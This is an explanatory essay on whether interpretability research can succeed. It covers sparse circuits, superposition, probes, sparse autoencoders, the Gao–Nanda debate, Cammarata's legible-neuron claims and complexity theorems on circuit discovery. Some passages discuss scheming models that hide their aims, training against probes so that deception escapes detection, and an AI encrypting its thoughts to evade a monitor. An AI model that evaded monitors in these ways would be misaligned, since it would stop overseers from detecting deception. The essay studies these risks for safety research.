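# Forecasting interpretability progress when experts disagree about whether it can succeed

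## What interpretability research is, and what could limit it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. These models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. An automatic training process, not a programmer, sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. According to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, conventional wisdom held for decades that such networks were "black boxes" that nobody could understand. Researchers have since explained parts of them, but disagree about how much further the work can go and whether its shortfalls so far come from poor tools or from the networks themselves.

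Why a model behaves well in tests matters for safety because some of the possible causes may not last. One way to look for the cause is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) counts this as a form of interpretability and finds it useful today, but warns that relying on it fully is brittle. The dispute about limits concerns the harder task of explaining the computation that produces the text.

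### Why readable weights explain so little

Anyone with a copy of a model can print every weight in it, but the printout explains little, even for a task as simple as closing a string in Python code. A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double, so a small language model trained on Python code has to match the marks to predict the next symbol correctly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this as one of twenty simple test tasks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

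The model first turns each piece of the text into a list of numbers. Each layer then multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The intermediate numbers are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with each input. A neuron is a single unit that produces one activation. The model has to keep track, somewhere in its activations, of the fact that a string opened with a double quotation mark until the string ends, but nothing in the list of weights labels where.

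Chris Olah, an early leader of the field, compares a neural network's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs, and its activations to the computer's memory. Olah points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that a statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for, and a reverse engineer starts without the variables' meanings. Interpretability is harder than the comparison suggests in one respect, because ordinary software had readable source code before someone compiled it. Training a neural network goes directly from a goal to a set of parameters, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* explains, so nobody has ever seen a readable version of the network, if one exists.

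Researchers can't understand the model by running it on every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 symbols. Olah is hopeful because the weights are a finite description of what the network does on every input, and because programmers manage to understand very large programs without trying every input.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

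Gao and colleagues made their example legible by forcing most of the model's weights to zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They could then follow how the model closes a string from start to finish. An early layer produces one signal that is positive at any opening quotation mark and another that is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later, an attention head, a component that brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

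Each of these signals is a feature, a pattern of internal activity that represents something. The connected parts that do the task together form a circuit, which here has 12 nodes and 9 connections. When the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average activity, the model still did the task. When they froze only the circuit, performance collapsed.

Ordinary networks are dense: almost none of their weights are zero. Across the test tasks, the smallest circuits that Gao and colleagues could isolate in a dense model were about 16 times larger than those in a sparse model of equal quality. Single weights in a dense network are also hard to explain, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models can be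 explained on their own, but that this is not true of dense models.

The leading explanation for this tangle is superposition, the storing of more features than a network has neurons, so that they overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes it as a network "simulating larger networks". Some arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose a layer has two neurons and five features to store. Each feature i gets a direction wᵢ of length 1 in the plane, and the activity of the layer is the sum

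x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₅w₅,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i. To read feature j, a later layer computes

wⱼ·x = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum at the end is interference. It disappears for every input only if all the directions are at right angles to each other, and a plane has room for only two such directions. The small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* arranged their features in regular shapes, including pentagons. In a pentagon, the five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart, so an active feature of strength 1 leaks about 0.31 into each neighbour. A later layer can subtract 0.31 and set negative results to zero, which removes the leak but also reduces the active feature to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes this same trade-off between suppressing interference and preserving the real values. The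 method depends on features being rare. If two features that are not neighbours occur together, their leaks add up to 0.62 in the feature between them, which still reads 0.31 after the subtraction although it is absent.

Researchers have three common tools for working with dense networks, and the quotation marks can illustrate each.

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. A researcher collects activations from many strings, labels each by its opening quotation mark, and fits a formula that predicts the label. Probes are easy to train, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image model in which a probe finds a "dog detector" one layer too early, because snouts, fur and eyes together already predict a dog. Similarly, if most double-quoted strings in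 the sample were English sentences, a probe for double quotation marks might detect English instead.

A **steering vector** is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. The simplest method takes two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the opening quotation mark, and uses the difference between their activations. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. Given a double-quoted string, the dense model became much more likely to close it with a single quotation mark. So the dense model has a direction that represents the type of mark and affects its answer. The result doesn't show whether the dense model also uses the same nine-connection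 circuit, and the researchers call it preliminary.

A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is a second network trained to split a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. It expands the activity x into a much longer list f, with one entry per feature, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training keeps the error ‖x − x̂‖² small and the number of active entries low. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. One entry might, for example, respond inside double-quoted strings. The rebuilt activity never matches the original exactly, and controlled experiments have tested how much that error matters.

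### Three things that "success" can mean

The most demanding goal is full reverse engineering, and the programme that pursues it is called ambitious interpretability. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, says the aim is to "fully understand how neural networks work", though this might not be possible. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a strict standard for full understanding. An explanation must let a researcher deduce the model's accuracy from its weights, without running it on samples, and must leave no more coincidence unexplained than training put there. Current language models have billions of parameters, but ARC applied this test to tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a sequence. Its researchers more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters. In the next one they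 studied closely, with 432 parameters, they worked out what several neurons compute, including running maxima of the inputs, but could not use that to estimate the model's accuracy adequately.

A second goal is to detect dangerous properties reliably. Olah writes that he wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers every situation, including those that no test contains, whereas machine learning normally measures average performance. In another circuit that Gao and colleagues studied, their model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. The model's good average score hid a weakness, but the researchers predicted from this mechanism that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

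Detection can mean finding a dangerous property or establishing that it is absent. Finding one may take only a single good probe, but establishing its absence takes much more. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that answering even one specific question perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns the answer, which involves most of the work of full reverse engineering.

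The least demanding goal is useful partial insight, which means knowing enough about a model to catch some problems or fix some faults. Pragmatic interpretability pursues this goal by applying partial understanding and simple tools that work on a model's internals to concrete safety problems. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the lab's interpretability team had moved from the ambitious programme to the pragmatic one. The team judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals for future ones. Robert Wiblin, a host of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, sets the standard at picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other safety techniques to catch what is missed.

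A researcher can be optimistic about one of these goals and pessimistic about another. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, said in a 2025 interview about the race to read AI minds that the idea of full understanding "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic route to robust guarantees, but he also pointed to things the field had already achieved. These remarks answer different questions, so quoting only one of them would make him seem simply pessimistic or optimistic about the field.

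### Methodological limits, intrinsic limits and deadlines

An attempt to explain a network may fail because of a methodological limit, which better tools, more labour or more computing power could remove. It may also fail because of an intrinsic limit, which lies in the networks or in the task of explaining them and which no method can remove. The failure often looks the same in both cases.

In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an SAE with 13 million features had found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but none for the street intersections and small coffee shops that Claude, the model under study, could also answer questions about. Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained, each rarer than those already found, and called them a possible "dark matter" of neural networks. He wrote that features below a certain frequency might be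 impossible to resolve without a significant breakthrough. He left open whether an SAE could become efficient enough to reach them, in which case the limit would be methodological.

Intrinsic limits come in three forms, and they threaten different goals.

The explanation may be **too long for a human** to follow. ARC explained a network with only 10 parameters by checking, one by one, the regions of input in which the network behaves as a linear formula. The number of these regions grows exponentially with depth, so the same kind of explanation for a much deeper network would be far longer than the network's list of weights. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Olah replies that organisation can make a long explanation understandable. Features often come in families, such as one feature for each orientation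 of a line, and people can understand a large database without reading every entry. AI systems could also do the reading. Olah compares the result to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which no human can follow in full, and adds that an AI auditor raises its own problem of trust. Length is therefore mainly a barrier to human understanding, and is a barrier to detection only if nobody can trust an automated reader.

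**Finding the explanation may take too much computation**, even if the explanation is short. The circuit for quotation marks fits in one diagram, but even 100 candidate connections have about 10^30 possible subsets, and a real network has vastly more candidates. Gao and colleagues avoided an exhaustive search by training a filter to switch off parts of the model that a task does not need. The filter left some unneeded parts, which they removed by hand. Success on one circuit does not prove that the shortcut would work on the hardest cases, which matter most to anyone who wants a guarantee.

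There may also be **no single correct explanation**. If s is a signal that marks single quotation marks and d is one that marks double ones, then the "any mark" feature is s + d and the "which mark" feature is d − s. Together, these two features carry exactly the same information as s and d. In the sparse model, the sum and difference fit the wiring better, because the attention head uses them for different purposes. In a dense network, thousands of connections may each use a different mixture, and no pair may fit the wiring better than the others. Gao and colleagues raise a related worry that the circuits found by earlier methods may partly reflect the abstractions that researchers chose. More computing power does not settle a choice between explanations that fit equally well, but the choice may not matter in practice, since a probe for the type of mark works under either description.

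A third kind of limit, which forecasters often miss, is a barrier that could be overcome, but not before the deadline, meaning the date by which a result must exist to affect the decisions it is meant for. *On optimism for interpretability*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, expresses confidence that the tools are possible but leaves open whether they will arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to have an impact within about ten years and gives extra weight to results within two to five. A method that matures in year fifteen would show that the barrier was methodological, but it would come too late for a decision in year five. Faster AI progress brings the decisions forward, but it may also speed up the research by automating much of it.

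A forecast of success by a deadline thus combines two judgements:

P(success by the deadline) = P(no intrinsic limit) × P(success by the deadline, given no intrinsic limit).

Suppose one researcher puts the chance that the problem is soluble at 80%, and the chance that it will be solved in time, if it is soluble, at 25%. Another puts them at 25% and 80%. Both arrive at a 20% chance of success, so a survey that asked only for that number would record them as agreeing. The first thinks the problem is soluble but slow, and should expect more money and staff to help. The second suspects that it is insoluble, and should want evidence on that point before spending much more.

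### Where AI control comes in

AI control is a set of safety measures meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. These measures do not depend on first explaining the model, so they appeal to people who doubt that an explanation will arrive in time. Control and interpretability compete for limited safety budgets, computing power and researchers' time. Google DeepMind's team argues that interpretability researchers' skills carry over well to other safety problems, so these researchers have a real choice between the two fields.

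Control can also use what interpretability research produces. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists probes and steering vectors as ways to monitor and control models, and Google DeepMind describes monitoring with probes as effective and light on computation. Probes add little computation because they work on activations that the model computes anyway. But a probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the danger, as in Olah's example of the dog. Work on better probes belongs to both fields, so a budget that lists interpretability and control separately will not always show what the money is spent on.

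## What the experts disagree about

In December 2025, researchers at two leading laboratories published opposite advice about whether to pursue full reverse engineering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, explained why it had given up that goal. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on sparse circuits, defended the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presented as his personal opinion. The two sides are closer than this suggests. Gao thanks Nanda for comments on a draft, and Nanda's team does not want ambitious work to stop.

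### Gao's case for full understanding

Easier methods already bring some benefit, so Gao has to justify attempting something much harder. One reason is that tests that only observe a model's behaviour can fail to show what explains it. A model may behave well because it shares its developers' aims, or because it is scheming (hiding its real aims until it can act on them). Both kinds of model could pass the same tests. Gao compares such testing to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each printout gives a little information and may mislead. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, and often exposes several false assumptions at once.

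Gao's other reason is that future models will probably be very different from today's, and Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break at some point. Someone who knows why a safety method works can judge which changes would break it, while someone who has only seen it work cannot. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a comparison with software, and Gao offers no case in which detailed understanding of one model carried over to a very different one.

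Gao compares two generations of circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and they did not try to explain the layers of neurons between the heads. OpenAI's sparse models handle behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is uneven, because the 2022 team studied an existing model while OpenAI trained new ones to be easy to interpret.

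Gao does not expect sparse training itself to scale to frontier models, but hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1 and use the lessons to attempt the same for GPT-2. Gao defends the programme as a bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded. Such a bet is worth making only if the chance of success is more than negligible, and Gao's essay gives no numerical estimate of that chance.

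### The obstacles, taken one by one

Google DeepMind's team bases its pessimism on specific obstacles. These are different kinds of limit, so a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

Superposition is harder to undo when a feature spans several layers. A researcher who examines one layer finds only a fragment of the feature, mixed with fragments of others, and has to work out which fragments in other layers belong to it. Gao names several possible ways around this, including methods that take apart a network's weights as well as its activations. If one of them works on a large model, then the barrier was a limit of the earlier methods.

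The second obstacle is the error that SAEs leave when they reconstruct a model's activity. Nanda's team sees no sign that it will go away. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants a complete account, because the unexplained part could contain the structure behind a rare and dangerous behaviour. But a persistent error in one family of tools is weak evidence about networks in general. It would point to an intrinsic limit only if every way of dividing up the activity left a similar error, and Gao's sparse models need no such reconstruction.

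Self-repair complicates experiments because researchers usually learn what a component does by removing it and measuring how much the answer changes, and other components may adjust and hide the effect. Suppose one attention head raises the right answer's score by 3 units and a later "negative head" responds by lowering it by 2. If a researcher removes the first head, the second stops responding, so the score falls by only 1 even though the first head was contributing 3. Better experiments can measure both effects in a pair like this, but a large model may contain very many such interactions. The problem looks milder in OpenAI's small sparse models, since nothing outside a frozen circuit took over its task.

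The fourth obstacle has grown because models now often work as agents, reasoning at length, calling other software and reading the results. At each step the model draws its next word at random from the probabilities it has computed, and that word becomes part of the next input. A circuit explains what happens within one step. If an explanation holds for 99.9% of steps and its failures are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of holding throughout a run of 1,000 steps. But much of what passes from step to step is text that people can read, and Nanda's team counts reading the chain of thought among the simple methods to try first.

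The team adds that it sees no sign of inherently interpretable models becoming efficient enough for frontier use. Gao agrees about the current technique but disagrees with the team about how much researchers can learn about large models from small, interpretable ones.

Google DeepMind's team says it cannot rule out that ambitious goals could be achieved with more time and investment, and it calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several". Its firmest advice is for the next researcher choosing a project, who it thinks will do more good working on safety-relevant tasks in modern models. That advice could be right even if Gao is also right that somebody should pursue full understanding.

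### Two ways to measure progress

Both sides think research goes astray without feedback, but they trust different measurements. Gao wants to test explanations directly. One test replaces a feature's activity with the activity its written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Another, called causal scrubbing, swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference. Gao reports that the strictest tests give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker tests and tighten them over time.

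Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on measures like reconstruction error and now considers that a tactical mistake. The team thinks a perfect reconstruction would be very valuable, but it could not say what a somewhat smaller error would allow anyone to do. It prefers proxy tasks with a clear outcome. In one, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others try to find the goal without being told what it is. The team recognises that proxies can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

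The two approaches have different weaknesses. If a score stays at zero until the technique is very good, a funder can't use it to tell whether this year's work helped. Success on a task with today's models doesn't settle Gao's question about very different models. Some work satisfies both standards, such as OpenAI's correct prediction about its bracket-counting circuit. Nanda's team accepts any falsifiable prediction drawn from an explanation as a proxy task, provided the phenomenon matters to the larger goal.

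### Whether anyone can rule out hidden structure

The commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* who raised the problem of hidden structure thinks full human understanding is unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no human mind can hold it all. The commenter argues that looking up only the parts relevant to each question does not help, because people would still have to go through all the detail to rule out hidden structure elsewhere.

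The remaining, weaker hope is that good but imperfect arguments about a model's internals will still be much more robust than pragmatic methods. The commenter finds this less likely than before because of self-repair and negative heads, and asks why anyone would still call such work ambitious. The commenter still likes most of the ambitious projects, expects them to carry over better to future models, and wants them in the overall portfolio, but objects mainly to praising the value of something that is probably impossible.

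Nanda's May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, makes a related argument about deception. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes its central distinction: Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

Some invented numbers show why a flag is much stronger evidence than a clean result. Suppose that 10% of models of some kind are deceptive, and that a tool flags half of the deceptive ones and 2% of the honest ones. A deceptive model is then 25 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. This likelihood ratio means that a flag raises the chance of deception from 10% to about 74%. A clean result lowers the chance only to about 5%. For a clean result to lower it to 0.1%, the tool would have to catch about 99% of deceptive models. Developers would also have to know that the tool was this reliable,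 even though the models that worry them most are more capable than any they have caught.

Nanda thinks no current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, so his pessimism about interpretability is no reason to prefer another method that promises certainty. He also argues that helping with the systems that come before superintelligence would be enough to justify investment. Gao's comparison with a debugger is still a fair reply on one point. If a scheming model and an honest one behave identically, outside tests cannot tell them apart, and even an unreliable look inside adds some evidence.

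### What happens when developers train against the tools

Another commenter under Gao's essay replies that there is a limit to what pragmatic tools can do. Suppose a developer has a probe for deceptive reasoning and trains the model until the probe no longer detects any. The model may have stopped reasoning deceptively, or it may now represent the deception in a form that the probe does not detect. Training rewards either change and favours whichever is easier to make, and the developer cannot tell from the probe which one took place.

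The commenter accepts that developers can slow this down, for instance by using the probe to choose between finished models, which puts less optimization pressure on the signal than training on it directly. A third participant is more pessimistic and imagines an AI that encrypts its thoughts so that a monitor can't read them.

On this argument, ambitious interpretability would help because a developer who understood the computation could see how a signal had failed and correct the underlying problem. The commenter also suggests that it may be harder to fool, but this is difficult to test while no ambitious method works on a large model. An incomplete circuit diagram has the same weakness as a probe if training can move the computation into the part the diagram leaves out.

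The second commenter also explains why people disagree about how promising the same research is. This commenter calls an agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, and such an agenda can look very limited today. Nanda's team has a shorter horizon, so it would rate the agenda lower without disputing any of the findings.

### The argument from complexity

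Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a more general objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They see neural networks as complex systems whose overall behaviour does not reduce to a short account of the parts. A large model can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress it into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommend representation engineering, a top-down approach that looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to high-level concepts and uses them to monitor or change behaviour.

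The complexity argument is that explanations are too long for humans, and Olah's replies about organisation and AI readers apply to it. It is a stronger objection to the goal of holding the whole model in mind than to the goal of learning how one dangerous behaviour arises, because the rest of the model may matter little to that behaviour, though nobody can be sure of this in advance.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend an approach similar in practice to that of Nanda's team. Representation engineering uses much the same tools as pragmatic interpretability, including directions that work as probes and steering vectors. Hendrycks and Hiscott base their advice on the nature of complex systems, while Nanda's team bases its advice on several years of disappointing results. A breakthrough in reverse engineering would undermine the argument from disappointing results sooner than the argument from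 complex systems.

Other critics still want to explain mechanisms but blame the methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of song lyrics on the blog of Chris Potts of Stanford University, mocks the enthusiasm for SAEs and predicts a win for causal methods, in which researchers change something inside a model and observe the effect on its behaviour. Song lyrics are weak evidence of anyone's research position, but these suggest that Potts thinks better methods could fix the field's trouble.

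### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already legible

The argument reached a much wider public on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He proposed, as what he called a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the evidence that networks are tangled and could study neurons directly without first untangling them. He had helped produce that evidence earlier, while at OpenAI.

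The most famous piece of that evidence is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition is the cause, the pairing is more or less arbitrary, and researchers need an SAE or something similar to separate the two. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to cat faces and car fronts, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

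Cammarata also withdraws a finding of his own. In 2019 he and Olah described a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought later neurons could recover the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with that structure. The toy networks of 2022 certainly did store more features than they had neurons, but his withdrawal weakens one of the main reasons for believing that large networks do so in the same way.

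Cammarata's experiments with image models support an alternative explanation. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He blames design faults for overloading the later layers, and weak tools for making them look worse. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger model had several more specific neurons.

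Cammarata's figures for language models are more tentative. Neurons in these models can take positive or negative values, and he judges the two directions, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, leaving 2–4% that nobody yet understands. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters. He thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with one function and expanded from it. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

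In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise to 90% is less dramatic than it looks because the models, tools and standard of judgement all changed in between. Cammarata warns that the score depends on how weak an activation a researcher includes and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the ship Titanic, for instance, also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. He advises readers to treat the score as a rough guide.

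### What the critics dispute

According to the same summary, Potts told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) that he objected that it stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

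Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons whose main job a person can name, while Hilton's 0.01% refers to how much of the computation anyone understands. Knowing what makes each neuron fire is not enough to know what neurons do together, and a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, plus larger combinations. ARC found the same gap in its 432-parameter network, where knowing what several neurons compute was not enough. Cammarata partly agrees. He says that his findings are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

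Hilton's organisation also has a different goal from making models readable. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a personal account of what it hopes to do. Researchers would watch structure form during training and use it to improve a mathematical estimate of how the model behaves. They would use this estimate to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure, even one that has never appeared in a test, and then train the model to lower that chance. Humans would not need to be able to understand the model, and a list of neuron descriptions would help only if it improved the estimate.

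The complaint that the essay was only a hunch is now somewhat weaker. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They report that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) and set the others to zero. In one Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%.

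An independent test complicates this result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger Gemma 3 models need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% in the largest, 37.9% in the smallest), but the largest needs about twenty times as many in total. Explaining a single prediction requires accounting for all of them, so explanations get longer as models grow, even though larger models look sparser. The test could also remove neurons that a rare behaviour depends on, because a behaviour that appears once in a million texts barely affects the average error.

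A similar worry is about the texts researchers use to test their explanations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that the field set out partly to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in new situations. A neuron's description may fit ordinary text well but fail on unusual inputs. In a comment on Gao's essay, a mathematician raised a more general version of this problem, asking whether each small region of the data might have a valid explanation while no single explanation covers them all. If so, researchers could not support a safety claim about all inputs even if every neuron's description passed its own test.

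Legible neurons already seem useful for more modest purposes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested them on safety tasks in open models. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. These results support Cammarata's claim that neurons are a good place to start. They also fit Nanda's judgement that the big picture has not changed much, because simple trained tools still match or beat neurons on most of these tasks.

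During talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Goodfire gains commercially if people believe that networks are legible, which is a reason to give extra weight to tests from outside the company.

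### Facts, goals and deadlines

Some of these disputes are factual, and experiments could settle them. Researchers can test whether large networks commonly pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and whether Cammarata's descriptions hold on rare inputs. They can also test whether lessons from small sparse models transfer to large ones, though that will take longer.

Some disagreements would remain even if the experts agreed on all the facts, because they have different goals. Hilton could accept every neuron description in Cammarata's essay and still say that the field understands almost nothing, because he wants to predict rare failures. The commenter who demands an answer that no hidden structure could undermine has a stricter goal than an auditor who hopes to catch one bad behaviour.

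Deadlines explain part of the disagreement between Nanda's team and Gao, but probably less than they seem to. The team says it would favour short feedback loops even if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, were twenty years away. With more time, then, the team would be more patient but still wouldn't adopt Gao's measures of progress.

| Who | Goal | Kind of limit asserted | Time scale | What they would support |
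|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Full understanding of how networks compute | Mostly methodological; admits that the goal may be impossible | Much more progress in the next few years; no date for full understanding | Sparse circuits, stricter tests of explanations and other ambitious methods |
| Google DeepMind (Nanda and colleagues) | Concrete help in making advanced AI go well | Practical obstacles to full reverse engineering; does not rule out success | Payoff within about ten years, with extra weight on two to five | Proxy tasks and simple tools, with ambitious work as one bet among several |
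| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Monitoring and changing high-level behaviour | Intrinsic: the system is too complex for a short account of its parts | None given | Top-down work such as representation engineering |
| Potts | Explanations that survive causal tests | Methodological: weak methods, SAEs above all | None given | Causal methods |
| Cammarata | Legible neurons and circuits in large models | Methodological: poor tools and a misreading of old evidence | Says most neurons are legible now; combinations remain open | Direct study of neurons and circuits, with AI agents running experiments |
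| Hilton | At ARC, estimates of rare failures from a model's structure | None asserted; very little understood so far | None given | At ARC, mathematical estimators of model behaviour |

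## What mathematical results say about limits

A theorem can sometimes show that a problem is insoluble, which no number of failed attempts can do. Researchers have proved results about two possible intrinsic limits: finding an explanation may take too much computation, and the evidence may never single out one explanation as correct. Each theorem holds under exact conditions, so a forecaster has to check whether real models, and the questions people need answered about them, meet those conditions.

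### How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of every transformer, the design behind current language models. They turned what researchers want from a circuit into exact problems. The central one is:

Given a network M, an input x and a number u, the task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), if one exists.

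They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. ("Quickly" here means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.) If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit then means showing that no input makes it disagree with the network.

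The search for a circuit stays hard even when the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small at once, though some other hard problems become manageable when a particular quantity is small. A network of 10,000 neurons contains about 2 × 10^39 sets of 12 neurons, and under standard assumptions no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case.

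Accepting an approximate answer makes finding the smallest circuit little easier. Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and methods that get as close to it as the user likes in exchange for more time. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method, including ones that are right only with high probability. These results alone do not exclude a fast method that finds a circuit within some fixed multiple of the smallest size, such as twice as large.

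| Question about a network | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Do u or fewer neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some set of u or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard (at least as hard as NP-complete problems) |
| Do k or fewer neurons overlap every circuit that reproduces the output? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
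| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one known neuron it cannot lose? | Fast | Open |

The last row describes a "quasi-minimal" circuit. To find one, a researcher puts the neurons in a list and removes them from one end. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some point a single removal breaks it. The researcher can find that point by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit includes one neuron it needs and possibly many it doesn't.

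Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a well-known automated method that removes one component at a time. The method is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look like the true circuit but often contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

Another easy task is to find neurons that respond to every example in one set and to none in another, because a researcher can check each neuron separately. Describing neurons, as Cammarata does, is close to this task. Finding which neurons jointly produce a behaviour is closer to the hard tasks.

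### From worst cases to trained networks

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) says that in the study of cognitive systems, "an intrinsic and irreducible computational hardness remains" even after researchers overcome every other obstacle. This hardness comes from worst-case theorems, which show that no fast method works on every network but leave open how hard the task is on the networks that training produces. The theorems therefore don't establish that ambitious interpretability is bound to fail.

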